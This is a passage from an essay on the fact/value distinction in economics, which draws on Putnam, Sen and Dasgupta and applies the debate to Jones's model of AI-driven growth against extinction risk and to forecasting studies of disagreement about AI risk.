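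Sen distinguishes an optimal option, which is at least as good as every other, from a maximal one, which no other option beats. In the table, both AI policies are maximal and neither is optimal. Sen thinks that reason requires people to choose a maximal option, but that reasoning may not determine which one. His example is a man who can stop terrorists from destroying the ancient city of Nineveh or from killing a thousand people elsewhere, but cannot do both. The man may be unable to rank the two outcomes even after thinking as hard as he can, and Sen denies that this is a failure of reasoning.

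Many decision theorists object to incomplete rankings because a person who has one can end up worse off through a series of swaps. Suppose a planner has the fast policy and agrees to exchange it for the cautious one, since neither is better. An adviser then offers a slightly worse version of the fast policy, with a gain of 16.5% and the same risk. The planner cannot rank this against the cautious policy either, so he accepts, and now has something plainly worse than he started with. Putnam discusses this objection using a woman torn between a religious life and a sensual one. He argues that she can refuse the swaps because she values choosing her way of life herself, and a life that somebody hands her is neither of the options she wants. This reply suits a personal decision better than a government's. A planner could instead refuse any option worse than one he has already given up, but the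 right choice would then depend on which offers came earlier.

### Jones's objection to low curvature

Jones also rejects a view because of what it implies, but in his case the view is expressed as a number. In his richer model he considers an AI that brings infinite consumption immediately, at the price of a one-time chance p that everyone dies. The planner accepts if

(1 − p) · U(with AI) > U(without AI),

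where U is the total welfare of everyone over time. If γ is 1 or less, utility has no upper limit, so infinite consumption makes U(with AI) infinite. Any chance of survival, however small, multiplied by infinity is still infinite. The planner would therefore accept a 99.9% chance of human extinction.

With γ = 2, the utility of a year of life is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and can never exceed 7. If consumption would otherwise stay where it is, the planner should accept a risk of up to one in seven (about 14%). Jones assumes that consumption would grow by 2% a year without AI, so there is more to lose, and the largest acceptable risk falls to 7.1%. With γ = 3, the largest acceptable risk is 2.6%.

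Jones writes that the result for γ of 1 or less "strikes me as unappealing", which he says is consistent with the large economic literature that concentrates on γ above 1. He keeps γ above 1 throughout the richer model. He had imagined a situation, worked out what a low γ implied society should do in it, and found that he could not accept the answer. No observation had contradicted the lower values, since nobody has ever been offered infinite consumption. Sen would use the same method to show that a judgment is non-basic. Logarithmic utility may seem a reasonable guide to how much risk a society should take until one considers a case like this.

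An ethical view can even determine how high γ has to be. With Jones's other assumptions, the largest acceptable risk is

1 / [(1 + 6x)(1 + x)], where x = γ − 1.

A reader who would never accept more than a one-in-five chance of extinction, whatever the reward, has to use a γ of at least about 1.42, the value at which the formula equals 1/5. Ruling out only values of 1 and below is not enough, because at γ = 1.01 the planner still accepts a 93% risk. The reader could instead keep a low γ and give up a different assumption, such as the rule that the planner should maximize expected utility.

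A follower of Robbins could treat this as one more conditional statement, that anyone who finds near-certain extinction unacceptable should not combine low curvature with that rule. This is a fair description of what Jones did, but it implies that the choice of γ depends on what the reader finds acceptable, so γ is not purely technical.

The follower of Robbins could say instead that γ measures people's tastes, and that Jones's reaction is rough evidence of what most people would refuse. Economists do estimate curvature from behaviour, such as how much people save, though these decisions are very different from a gamble on human extinction. Jones's word "unappealing" could express either a guess about people's tastes or an ethical objection. Suppose a good survey found that most people would accept a 90% risk of extinction for infinite consumption. If Jones then withdrew his objection, it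 was a guess about tastes. If he still thought the planner would be wrong to accept, his objection was ethical.

Even if γ does measure a taste, the planner needs a reason to follow it. Broome (2008), in *Why economics needs ethical theory*, argues that economists base value on people's preferences to avoid making value judgments themselves, and that this commits them to implausible ethical views. Here the planner would be assuming that it is acceptable for people alive today to gamble with the existence of all later generations according to their own taste for risk.

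## Putnam's case that facts and values are entangled

In 1967 Sen showed that people can argue about value judgments, but he kept part of the view he was criticising. He assumed that a judgment such as "capital punishment is barbarous" combines agreement with a command to abolish capital punishment and a factual claim that it has features people usually associate with barbarity. Putnam calls this way of finding the factual part "a stupendous mistake". If "barbarous" meant whatever people usually call barbarous, then someone who said that most people fail to see how barbarous executions are would be contradicting herself. On the same account of "courage", Socrates would be contradicting himself when he argued that people commonly mistake rashness for courage. Putnam holds that describing and valuing depend on each other, and that many such statements therefore cannot be divided into a factual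 part and a value part. He calls this the entanglement of fact and value.

Putnam accepts a distinction between facts and values but rejects a dichotomy, the claim that every judgment falls on one side only and that those on the value side cannot be rationally argued. Judgments that use words like "ought", "duty" and "wrong" form a recognisable group, and it is sometimes useful to pick them out, just as it is useful to tell chemical judgments from others. Nobody infers from the chemical case that all non-chemical judgments are alike, or that they are matters of taste. Because the dichotomy has to cover every judgment, a large class of judgments that both describe and evaluate would refute it, but the distinction could still be useful even if it did not apply to them.

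He has three arguments against the dichotomy, and they establish different amounts about the numbers in an economic model.

### A narrow idea of a fact

Putnam first argues that the dichotomy depended on a theory of facts that nobody now accepts. Hume thought of a fact, roughly, as something that can give people a sense impression. When he looked for the fact that makes ingratitude a crime, he found ill will or indifference in the ungrateful person and a feeling of blame in the onlooker, but not the wrongness itself. Putnam points out that Hume used the same argument to deny that anyone observes one event making another happen. Many philosophers who accept the argument about ethics reject it about causes.

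The logical positivists started from a similar idea and sorted statements into three classes. Analytic statements are true because of what their words mean, like "all bachelors are unmarried", and the positivists put all of mathematics in this class. Synthetic statements are ones observation can confirm or refute. The positivists classed everything else, including ethics, as nonsense, meaning that it could stir feelings but could not be true or false. In 1928 Rudolf Carnap, a leading positivist, held that every factual statement could be translated into statements about somebody's own sense experiences.

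Physics made this view hard to maintain. Experiments in 1909 had convinced most physicists that atoms were real, and by the 1930s they were working with electrons, neutrons and curved space-time, none of which anyone can observe directly. In 1938 Carnap conceded that scientists may adopt a term like "electron" without defining it by observations, as long as the theory predicts experience better with the term than without it. But if we can test only the whole theory against experience, we can't rule out a single sentence merely because no observation corresponds to it.

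The American philosopher W. V. Quine attacked the other half of the scheme in 1951. The positivists had to classify each scientific statement as a definition or a report of fact, and Quine thought that most of science could not be sorted this way. Physicists accept the conservation of energy partly because it agrees with experiments and partly because it makes their theories more elegant, and nobody can say how much of the principle comes from each source. Quine described the body of knowledge people inherit as "a pale grey lore, black with fact and white with convention", and found no purely black or purely white threads in it. Putnam thinks Quine went too far at first, since "all bachelors are unmarried" is true by definition. He keeps a modest distinction between definitions and reports of fact but rejects a strict dichotomy, as he does with facts and values.

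The economist and philosopher Vivian Walsh then extended the metaphor. If a theory can be black with fact and white with convention, he wrote, it might also be "red with values", as far as the positivists could tell. They no longer held that each sentence is tested against experience on its own, so they had no way to separate a theory's values from its facts and conventions.

Walsh concludes only that a theory might contain values, because the positivists' reason for thinking that factual science cannot contain them failed. This does not show that any particular theory contains values, still less that a particular number does. A hazard rate for human extinction and the charge of an electron are both theoretical quantities that nobody can observe directly, yet people with opposite moral views report the same charge.

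O'Neill and Uebel (2008), in *Logical Empiricism as Critical Theory?*, add that critics of positivism in economics seldom discuss what the positivists wrote. Otto Neurath, a member of the Vienna Circle, where logical positivism began, wrote economics that openly concerned human welfare. He denied that money could measure welfare adequately, accepted comparisons of welfare between people, and criticised Robbins. So even if Putnam is right that positivism encouraged Robbins to exclude ethics from economics, positivism did not require economists to do so.

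### Simplicity and other epistemic values

Putnam's second argument is meant to show that values are present in science. When theories agree with the same observations, scientists have to choose between them by asking which is simpler, more coherent, more plausible or easier to reconcile with what they already accept. These standards are epistemic values. Putnam follows the American philosopher Charles Peirce in treating judgments about them as normative, because they concern how people ought to reason.

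Putnam's example is a theory of gravitation that Alfred North Whitehead published in 1922. Like Einstein's theory, it agreed with special relativity and predicted the bending of light by gravity, the peculiar orbit of Mercury and the exact orbit of the Moon. Physicists accepted Einstein's theory and rejected Whitehead's about fifty years before anyone thought of an observation that could decide between them.

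Several philosophers tried to replace such judgments with a rule. Carnap looked for an algorithm that would choose the best hypothesis, but his worked only for very simple problems, such as estimating the share of red balls in an urn from a sample. Karl Popper wanted scientists to test every theory that observation could refute and keep those that passed. The scientist Jacob Bronowski objected in a letter to Popper that scientists receive too many crazy theories to test them all. Nor can anyone check independently whether simpler theories are true more often, because researchers already use simplicity and coherence to decide which past theories were true.

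O'Neill and Uebel accept that a commitment to empirical science is a commitment to a value, but they call that value epistemic, not moral or political. Someone who wants theories that describe and predict well can judge a method by whether it serves that goal, without asking whether equality matters. Putnam agrees that the two kinds of value serve different concerns, since simplicity helps people describe the world correctly and compassion does not.

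This reply seems decisive for numbers. Suppose two economists extend the same record of past growth by ten years. One prefers a straight line because it is simple, and the other prefers a curve because it fits the last few years better. They will forecast different growth rates, but not because they feel differently about inequality or future generations. A test of whether a number depends on ethics must therefore compare people who share standards of reasoning as well as evidence. A parameter can depend on epistemic values and still be purely technical.

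The argument does more damage to Robbins, who thought that people cannot reason about questions of value. Physicists judged Whitehead's theory implausible, gave reasons, and largely agreed. Putnam adds that the usual objections to ethical truth also apply to judgments of simplicity and plausibility. Nobody has a sense organ for either goodness or simplicity, and cultures also disagree about what is plausible. A follower of Robbins could answer that physicists mostly share their epistemic values, whereas Buddha and Lenin had different ethical values. Putnam would reply that some people settle factual questions by the authority of a preacher or a party. Scientists think their own methods are better, and they still think so after learning that they can defend those methods only by using them.

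### Why "cruel" has no obvious factual core

O'Neill and Uebel point out that choosing which truths to mention, Sen's topic in *Description as Choice*, is compatible with value-free science, because the chosen truths could all be stated in neutral words. Putnam's third argument is about the words used to state them. Thick concepts both describe and evaluate, whereas thin concepts such as "good" and "wrong" evaluate but describe little.

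Putnam's main example is "cruel". If a parent asks what a child's teacher is like and hears that he is very cruel, the answer criticises him both as a teacher and as a man. Adding that he is a good man, without further explanation, would baffle the parent. Yet a historian can also write that a monarch was exceptionally cruel and that the cruelties of the regime provoked rebellions. Here the word accurately describes what caused the rebellions.

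Someone who believes in the dichotomy has to say that "cruel" combines a neutral description with a negative attitude. Hare suggested something like this, with "causing to suffer deeply" as the description and "wrong" as the attitude. Putnam objects that the description covers the wrong cases. Before anaesthetics, surgeons caused terrible pain without normally being cruel. Deliberately corrupting a gifted young person to keep him from ever using his talent is extremely cruel, even if he never feels any obvious pain.

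The description is not neutral either, since both "deep" and "suffering" mean more than the amount of pain. A defender could try to exclude the surgeon by adding "unnecessarily", but whether pain is necessary depends on which purposes are worth it, and the surgeon's purpose counts because people value the patient's life. Every such repair seems to bring in another evaluation.

The philosopher John McDowell gave a general reason to expect this. If "cruel" had a neutral core that picked out exactly the cruel acts, an outsider who saw nothing objectionable in cruelty, and could not imagine why others did, could learn that core and apply the word correctly to new cases. McDowell doubts that such an outsider could do this. To see that the corruption of the young person belongs with torture and not with surgery, he would need some grasp of what people care about when they call things cruel. He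 would not have to share the concern, but he would have to be able to imagine it. Putnam similarly argues that a person who thought courage meant "not afraid to risk life and limb" could not tell it from foolhardiness.

### Attempts to separate the parts

Hare defended the separation of description from evaluation with a story about two schoolboys. One spat in the other's face, and the victim hit him. When the teacher called the blow rude, the victim grinned and agreed. According to Hare, the boy accepted that the blow met the conditions for being rude without condemning it, so the description can be separated from the evaluation. Putnam replies that the boy may have thought there was something wrong with rudeness but that the provocation outweighed it. On this reading, his judgment against rudeness was, in Sen's terms, non-compulsive. Putnam also observes that "it is sometimes right to be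 rude" is worth saying, whereas "it is sometimes right to go to a restaurant" is not. The first remark has a point only because calling an action rude normally counts against it.

John Mackie treated an act's cruelty as a natural fact, such as that someone caused pain just for fun, and asked what connects this fact to the act's wrongness. He thought that wrongness would have to be a very strange property, since merely recognising it would have to move people to act, and he concluded that nothing has it. Putnam objects that people often recognise that something is good but feel no wish to pursue it, because they are bored, weak or in despair. He also thinks Mackie mistakenly took "cruel" for a neutral label. But Putnam declines to answer Mackie's question about how values fit into the natural world, saying that philosophers have not managed to explain in naturalistic terms how mathematics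 is possible either.

Bernard Williams, who gave thick concepts their name, accepted that "Peter is cruel" can be true, but only relative to some social world, like all ethical statements. He denied that it could belong to the "absolute conception of the world", a description in the vocabulary of a finished physics that is independent of any observer's point of view. Putnam replies that "grass is green" is not part of finished physics either. Walsh adds that economists cannot ignore a drought that ruins grassland, or consumers who refuse to buy a certain shade of green. Williams's distinction therefore excludes nearly all economic data from the absolute conception, along with judgments of cruelty. It cannot separate technical numbers from ethical ones, because it also excludes the number of tins of green paint a firm sold, which people with opposite moral views still have to agree on.

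Putnam also rejects Williams's relativism. He accepts that people's culture shapes their judgments, but denies that this makes those judgments true only for that culture. Some people are drawn to relativism because they fear that the alternative is to force their values on everyone else. Putnam instead proposes that people investigate and discuss together, recognizing that any of them may be wrong, though he does not promise that they will agree.

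Other philosophers accept that outsiders could not master a thick word and still think it has separable descriptive and evaluative parts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, McDowell's argument rules out a neutral description that covers exactly the same cases as the word, but the parts can be separable without such a description. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka propose that to call a distribution "just" is to say that it is good and that it has certain features, which the word leaves unspecified, that make any distribution with them good. The evaluation is then "good", and the description is only that the features concern how things are distributed. An outsider who knows this still cannot say which distributions are just, because that depends on which features make a distribution good.

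This analysis may well be right, but it is little help to someone who wants to keep values out of welfare economics. Two economists who disagree about whether equality or reward for effort makes a distribution good will count different distributions as just, even though they agree about what "just" means.

Pekka Väyrynen makes a more radical objection in *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty* (2013), arguing that the overall evaluation is not part of a thick word's meaning at all. According to the book's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his account of "lewd" starts from the fact that most people who use the word disapprove of open sexual display. Since this is common knowledge, listeners assume that anyone who uses the word disapproves too. Using the word therefore regularly implies disapproval, in the way that a listener might infer a speaker's politics from the name he uses for a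 disputed territory.

Väyrynen discusses a person who enjoyed a carnival but complains that it wasn't lewd, and hopes it will be next year. If "lewd" meant something bad, the complaint should sound incoherent, and arguably it doesn't. He also offers an explanation of why nobody can give a neutral definition of a thick word. How offensive a remark must be to count as rude may depend on the setting, just as the height that counts as tall depends on whether the conversation is about children or basketball players. No fixed height defines "tall", but this doesn't make tallness a value.

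An experiment reported in the *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* tested sentences in which a speaker calls an action rude and then denies saying anything negative about the person who did it. People found the evaluation significantly harder to take back than an ordinary conversational hint. The researchers also concluded that the results did not match what those who place the evaluation in the word's meaning predict. Väyrynen's theory is consistent with the first finding, since he denies that the evaluation is an ordinary hint and expects such a blunt retraction to sound odd.

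The dispute matters a great deal to Putnam's argument. Kyle, in *Review of The Lewd, the Rude, and the Nasty*, observes that philosophers who draw large conclusions from thick concepts often assume that the evaluation is part of what makes a sentence true or false. If Väyrynen is right, "that was lewd" could be a plain factual statement made among people who usually disapprove of such conduct, and Putnam could no longer use thick words to refute the fact/value dichotomy. Väyrynen's case seems more persuasive for "lewd" than for "cruel". We can fairly easily describe in neutral words the conduct that "lewd" covers, but it is hard to say what torture and the ruin of a talent have in common except that both wrong somebody in a similar way.

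### From a word to a number

Putnam thinks welfare economists need thick words. Sen judges how well people live by their capabilities, meaning their freedom to do and be what they have reason to value. Putnam lists the terms this approach needs, including "well nourished", "premature mortality", "self-respect" and "able to take part in the life of the community", and says nearly all of them are entangled. The hazard rate in an AI model depends on the term "catastrophe", which also looks entangled.

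But an economist has to turn a word into a number before entering it into a model. To measure premature mortality, someone first has to define which deaths are premature, and after that anyone can count them. Suppose a ministry can afford only one of two health programmes. One would prevent 100 deaths at age 72, and the other 60 deaths at age 40.

| Definition of premature mortality | Prevented by the programme for 72-year-olds | Prevented by the programme for 40-year-olds |
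|---|---|---|
| Deaths before 70 | 0 | 60 |
| Deaths before 75 | 100 | 60 |
| Years of life lost before 75 | 300 | 2,100 |

Given the records and the definitions, calculating all six figures is purely technical. But the second definition favours one programme, while the first and third favour the other. The death records cannot show which definition is right, because that depends on whether a death at 72 matters as much as a death at 40.

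The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel used a similar point to defend value-free science. He distinguished appraising something, which means approving or disapproving of it, from characterising it, which means estimating how far it meets an agreed standard. A vet who says that an animal is anaemic may only be reporting that it meets the usual definition. Putnam's arguments do not rule this out. The stand-in "death before 75" is a clear quantity even if McDowell is right and it does not cover exactly the deaths that people would call premature. Many would use that word for the death of a healthy 80-year-old killed by a careless driver.

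Putnam would also agree with Nagel that a scientist's values must never dictate the answer to a question. He accepts this rule from Max Weber, which does allow values to influence which question to study. For example, an official who wants the programme for older people to look good must not invent deaths at 72. Putnam adds only that the words in both the question and the answer usually carry values. He does not think this makes the answer inaccurate, since "courageous" can be exactly the right description of an action without being value-free.

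Sometimes nothing important is lost when researchers replace an everyday concept with a technical one. Ohnesorge (2025), in *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, gives the example of earthquakes. The early Rossi-Forel scale ranked them in ten levels, using signs such as "general panic" and "great disaster", and there was no reason to think that the step from level 3 to 5 was as large as the step from 5 to 7. Seismologists found a proper quantity only when they stopped designing the measure around what the public cared about. People can accept this because a measure of an earthquake's size, unlike a measure of welfare, does not have to show how good or bad something is.

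Giving a word a purely technical definition in economics does not stop people from drawing practical conclusions from it. *Democratising Measurement* (Alexandrova and Fabian, 2022) gives "discount rate" and "cost of living" as terms that economists have defined this way. It adopts Elizabeth Anderson's definition of thick concepts, on which people draw conclusions about what to do from the fact that such a concept applies. If a ministry reports that premature mortality has risen, readers will conclude that it ought to do something, and they may not know that its officials chose not to count deaths after 70. This happens whether the evaluation is part of the meaning of "premature", as Putnam thinks, or only something people take a speaker to imply, as Väyrynen thinks.

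Measurement can also involve value judgments when all the words are neutral. Ohnesorge calls a choice in measurement value-laden if the evidence does not settle it and it has morally significant consequences. The choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit has no such consequences. But a country's carbon emissions can be counted from the goods it produces or from the goods it consumes, and the choice affects which countries other governments hold responsible. Neither definition contains a thick word, so a reader who checked a model only for words like "cruel" would miss choices like this one.

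A number can be technical once somebody has defined it, and the ethical question is who chose the definition and why. Alexandrova and Fabian describe three ways to choose a definition. Researchers can treat the term as technical and pick whatever definition proves most useful. They can argue for a definition on ethical grounds, using their own judgment or their discipline's. Or they can settle it through a legitimate political process that includes the people it will affect. Alexandrova and Fabian think this third way is the responsible choice in public policy, other things being equal. They tried it with Turn2us, a British anti-poverty charity, defining "thriving" together with its staff and the people it helps.

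Some economists call life satisfaction a democratic measure of well-being, since it lets each person judge by whatever matters to them. Alexandrova and Fabian object that nobody asked those people whether a score from 1 to 10 represents their idea of well-being. Ohnesorge doubts that consulting people can produce a sound measure. Different groups will want different definitions, and he sees no evidence that a scale designed for each group would have equal steps, as temperature scales do. He may be right, but the existing well-being scales have not been shown to have equal steps either, so his objection gives no reason to prefer a definition that researchers choose alone.

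Alexandrova and Fabian find that researchers commonly justify a definition by its convenience, saying that it fits their measuring tools, a new dataset or earlier models. Even without such pressures, no measure can do everything people want of it. LSE's *Measurement requires compromises* (2026) summarises a study by Alessandra Basso and Alexandrova, who examined the World Inequality Report 2022 and found that the designers of such measures have to trade off competing demands case by case. A ministry might count only deaths before 70 because its old records stop there. Anyone who used the figure to choose between the two programmes would then be giving no weight to the deaths of people in their seventies, even though the ministry's officials had made no judgment about them.

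## Dasgupta's reply that economists disagree about facts

Many economists who used the ministry's figure would deny that they were taking an ethical position. The Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta thinks their disputes are mostly about facts. In *What Do Economists Analyze and Why* (2005), he traced the history of development economics, which studies how poor countries become richer, and found that in professional debates on policy, economists speak or write as though they agree on values. For example, two economists arguing about a minimum wage may both want poor workers to earn more, but disagree about how many of them employers would dismiss. Social thinkers, by contrast, often say that people disagree about policy because they disagree about what makes a life go well, or about how far one person's well-being may be traded off against another's.

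Some ethicists conclude from this interest in facts that modern economics is an ethical desert. Dasgupta replies that economists aren't trying to be value-free. He says they seldom discuss ethics because others laid the ethical foundations of their subject more than fifty years ago, broadly enough to include the various ethical theories as special cases. Unlike Robbins, who wanted to keep ethics out of economic science, Dasgupta thinks ethics is already part of economics and needs little further attention. Dasgupta (2007) returned to the subject in *Reply to Putnam and Walsh*, starting from the same popular idea that political differences come from ethical differences.

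But a framework that includes every ethical theory as a special case does not determine which one to use. The planners in Jones's table all use the same framework but run the AI for very different lengths of time. Agreement on a value judgment doesn't make it a fact either. If every modeller chose γ = 2 because lower values had repugnant implications, they would argue only about the hazard rate, and their debate would look purely factual. But someone with the same evidence and different ethics could still choose another γ.

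### Putnam and Walsh's answer

In *A Response to Dasgupta*, Putnam and Walsh accused Dasgupta of seriously misreading what Putnam meant by entanglement. In *Facts, Theories, Values and Destitution in the Works of Sir Partha Dasgupta* (2007), they also rejected his history, arguing that Bergson and Samuelson, whom he credited with laying the foundations, were trying to give economists a way to avoid ethical commitments altogether. Yet they admired his books on poverty and destitution, which they thought combined rigorous models with humane values and an up-to-date knowledge of moral philosophy. They thought his account of economics obscured what was best in his work.

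In *Entanglement throughout Economic Science*, Putnam and Walsh (2009) pointed out that Dasgupta had cited Putnam in 1993 and accepted the entanglement of theory, facts and values. He had also constructed a "social evaluation function", a way of ranking social situations that openly compares one person's well-being with another's and includes ethical considerations besides utility. According to Putnam and Walsh, he is so confident of his colleagues' moral support that he seldom discusses ethical issues. They complained that he presented this work as "welfare theory", a separate branch of economics, which gives opponents an excuse to ignore it. They concluded that if facts and values are entangled throughout economics, the idea of a separate welfare economics is meaningless.

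They may be right that the label lets other economists assume that someone else will deal with values, but their conclusion seems too strong. By Putnam's own standard, a distinction can be useful without covering every case. Working out which policy is best is noticeably different from estimating how fast incomes will grow, even if some work is hard to classify.

Li (2019), in *Morality and value neutrality in economics*, observes that Putnam and Walsh rely mainly on epistemic values such as coherence and plausibility. Finding these in every branch of economics gives no reason to expect ethical values in every branch. Li has a different argument for calling all economics a moral science. Economists explain what people do by assuming they have certain aims and face certain constraints. In the ultimatum game, for instance, one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject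 the offer, leaving both with nothing. Li argues that an economist who reports how many people reject low offers explains nothing without attributing some aim to them, such as fairness. But Li also thinks economists have no special expertise in choosing between ultimate aims and must take these as given.

An economist can attribute a concern for fairness to a player without sharing it. Mongin illustrates this with an actor playing Hamlet, who makes Hamlet's statements without judging them true. In Mongin's account, an economist makes a value judgment only by sincerely asserting a statement that contains an evaluative term. So Jones, who isn't prescribing anything, makes evaluative statements but no value judgments, while a minister who adopts one of his results as policy does make a value judgment.

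### A scale of neutrality

Mongin places the main views about values in economics on a scale with four positions.

| Position | Claim | Whom Mongin associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong neutrality | Economists should never make value judgments in their professional work | Robbins |
| Weak neutrality | Economists may make some, but these are few, easy to find and separable from the rest | Bergson, Samuelson, Little |
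| Weak non-neutrality | Economists may make some, and these are often hard to find, numerous and sometimes inseparable from factual judgments | Mongin himself |
| Strong non-neutrality | Value judgments and factual judgments can never be separated | Myrdal |

Dasgupta seems closest to weak neutrality, since he thinks economics has ethical foundations that economists can set aside while they study facts. Putnam and Walsh are somewhere between Mongin and Myrdal. The two middle positions differ over what Mongin calls the containment claim, that economists can keep their value judgments on a short, separate list.

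Mongin imagines asking economists whether various sentences express value judgments. Nearly all would say that "the more equal the income distribution, the more just it is" does, and that a comparison of two distributions by the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, does not. But they would divide over "people with less than $5 a day are living in a state of poverty". This last sentence comes from development economics, Dasgupta's own field, where two economists could agree on every family's income and still disagree about whether poverty had fallen, because one draws the line at $5 and the other at $2. To a listener this would sound like a dispute about facts.

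Jones's model also counts against the containment claim, since none of its parameters represents the judgment that extinction is only as bad as the individual deaths.

Su and Colander (2013), in *A failure to communicate*, think that Dasgupta and Putnam agree much more than they realised. They place Dasgupta in the tradition of John Stuart Mill and John Neville Keynes. Unlike the logical positivists, economists in this tradition accept that facts and values are intertwined. They still separate the science of what is from the art of deciding what ought to be done, whereas followers of Adam Smith blend the two. On this reading, Dasgupta can admit that "destitution" is a value-laden word, and Putnam can accept that it is convenient to separate the science from the art. This would resolve much of the quarrel, but the two sides would still have to decide whether the values used in the art are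 settled.

The division also assumes that economists can do the science without ethics. Reiss (2017) challenges this in *Fact-value entanglement in positive economics*, arguing that facts and values are entangled when economists develop theories, form concepts, build models, test hypotheses and decide whether to accept them. According to a reading group's summary of the article (Lassila, Uotinen and colleagues, 2021), he is arguing against the idea that people can know facts without relying on non-epistemic values, such as ideas of good and wrong. Li's objection to Putnam and Walsh therefore doesn't apply to him.

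If Reiss is right, some disagreements that economists describe as factual are partly ethical. But his argument about the stages of research does not show that every number produced at those stages depends on ethics, so each parameter has to be tested separately.

### Which disputes decide the answer in Jones's model

In Jones's model, a factual or an ethical disagreement can change what society should do. If two economists both use logarithmic utility (γ = 1) and expect 10% growth, but one puts the hazard rate at 1% and the other at 2%, the first recommends 40 years of AI and the second none. If they agree on 1% but one raises γ to 2, that economist recommends only 4.5 years. The disagreement about the hazard rate is factual as long as they mean the same thing by a catastrophe. The disagreement about γ is at least partly ethical if, like Jones, they reject some values of γ because of what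 those values would allow.

Jones's formulas give the following running times for other hazard rates, again with 10% growth.

| Hazard rate per year | Years of use, γ = 1 | Years of use, γ = 2 | Years of use, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5% | 6.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 40 | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| 0.5% | 140 | 11 | 5.7 |
| 0.1% | 940 | 27 | 14 |

Economists who agreed that the hazard rate was above the break-even point of about 1.7% could ignore their differences over γ. These differences matter more as the hazard rate falls. At 0.1%, the logarithmic planner runs the AI about 35 times as long as the planner with γ = 2. So how much the ethical dispute over γ matters depends on the facts about the AI's safety.

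### What divides people over AI risk

Dasgupta's claim is about what people actually disagree on, which researchers have studied in the case of AI. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. The participants were forecasters and AI specialists, not economists, so the project offers only indirect evidence about Dasgupta's profession.

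For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI. The sceptics had all put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%. Nine of them were superforecasters, generalists who are unusually good at predicting events. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. For eight weeks the participants read, debated online and held regular video calls with members of the other group. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and looked for "cruxes", questions that would mostly be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates.

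| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to governments' and the public's growing response to AI, not to the sceptics' arguments. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap between the groups, because each could summarise the other's case well. Some change in beliefs is common in adversarial collaborations. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in them, about 34% said that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% said that nobody's had, and the rest found it hard to say.

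Short-term predictions explained little of the gap either. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find an AI with dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Events can still show that such forecasts are wrong. In an earlier tournament run by the institute, superforecasters expected AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and AI experts expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in 2025.

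The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* traces the disagreement to long-term expectations. The concerned and sceptical groups differed over how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. These differences are all about facts rather than values, which supports Dasgupta's reply.

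The design of the study made this result likely, though. The researchers asked for the probability of an event they had defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Participants' estimates therefore could not show disagreement about how bad that event would be or how much growth would justify the risk. When they were asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population and very low well-being, the medians were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. The longer period explains part of the change, so the wider definition may explain only some of it.

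Another difference, in epistemic values rather than ethics, fits neither of Dasgupta's categories well. The concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, and the sceptics doubted that such arguments help in predicting the future. The sceptics also assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinctions that followed the arrival of more intelligent species.

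Large differences in estimates also did not always lead to disagreement over policy. One sceptic thought that governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying, because both were "too damn high". This value judgment makes the factual dispute irrelevant to the decision.

In Jones's model, differences over values could also outweigh the gap in estimates. If the risk is spread evenly over the 77 years to 2100, the concerned group's 20% is a hazard of about 0.29% a year and the sceptics' 0.12% is about 0.0016%. With 10% growth and γ = 2, a concerned planner would run the AI for 16 years and a sceptical one for 68. But a concerned planner with logarithmic utility would run it for 285 years, despite thinking it more than 180 times as dangerous as the sceptic does. These figures are only illustrative, because Jones's hazard applies while society is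 running the AI, whereas the participants' estimates also reflect how they expected society to respond.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong, in *Why They Disagree* (2025, revised September 2026), found a similar pattern among guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. They used several language models to extract the guests' arguments and compare optimists with pessimists. They then counted "root" disagreements, those that would remain if the others were resolved. On existential risk, about 40% of these concerned causes, 26% forecasts, 19% present facts and only 11% what is desirable. On jobs, 7% concerned what is desirable.

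Speakers often leave their values unstated, so the researchers also had the models infer missing premises. But a difference over trade-offs may never come up in a debate about whether AI is dangerous. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, an optimist, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both treat extinction as unacceptable. Jones's planners also all want to avoid extinction, yet they accept very different risks.

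Trade-offs were harder to avoid when the subject was jobs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs. Koçak and colleagues found that the two men disagree about whether the gains will spread widely and whether displaced workers will recover without help. Evidence could settle those questions. But Altman and Dalio also disagree about whether a change that benefits people on average calls for urgent action on behalf of those it harms. That dispute is about how far one person's gain makes up for another's loss, and Dasgupta thinks economists seldom disagree about that.

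## Can the hazard rate be purely technical?

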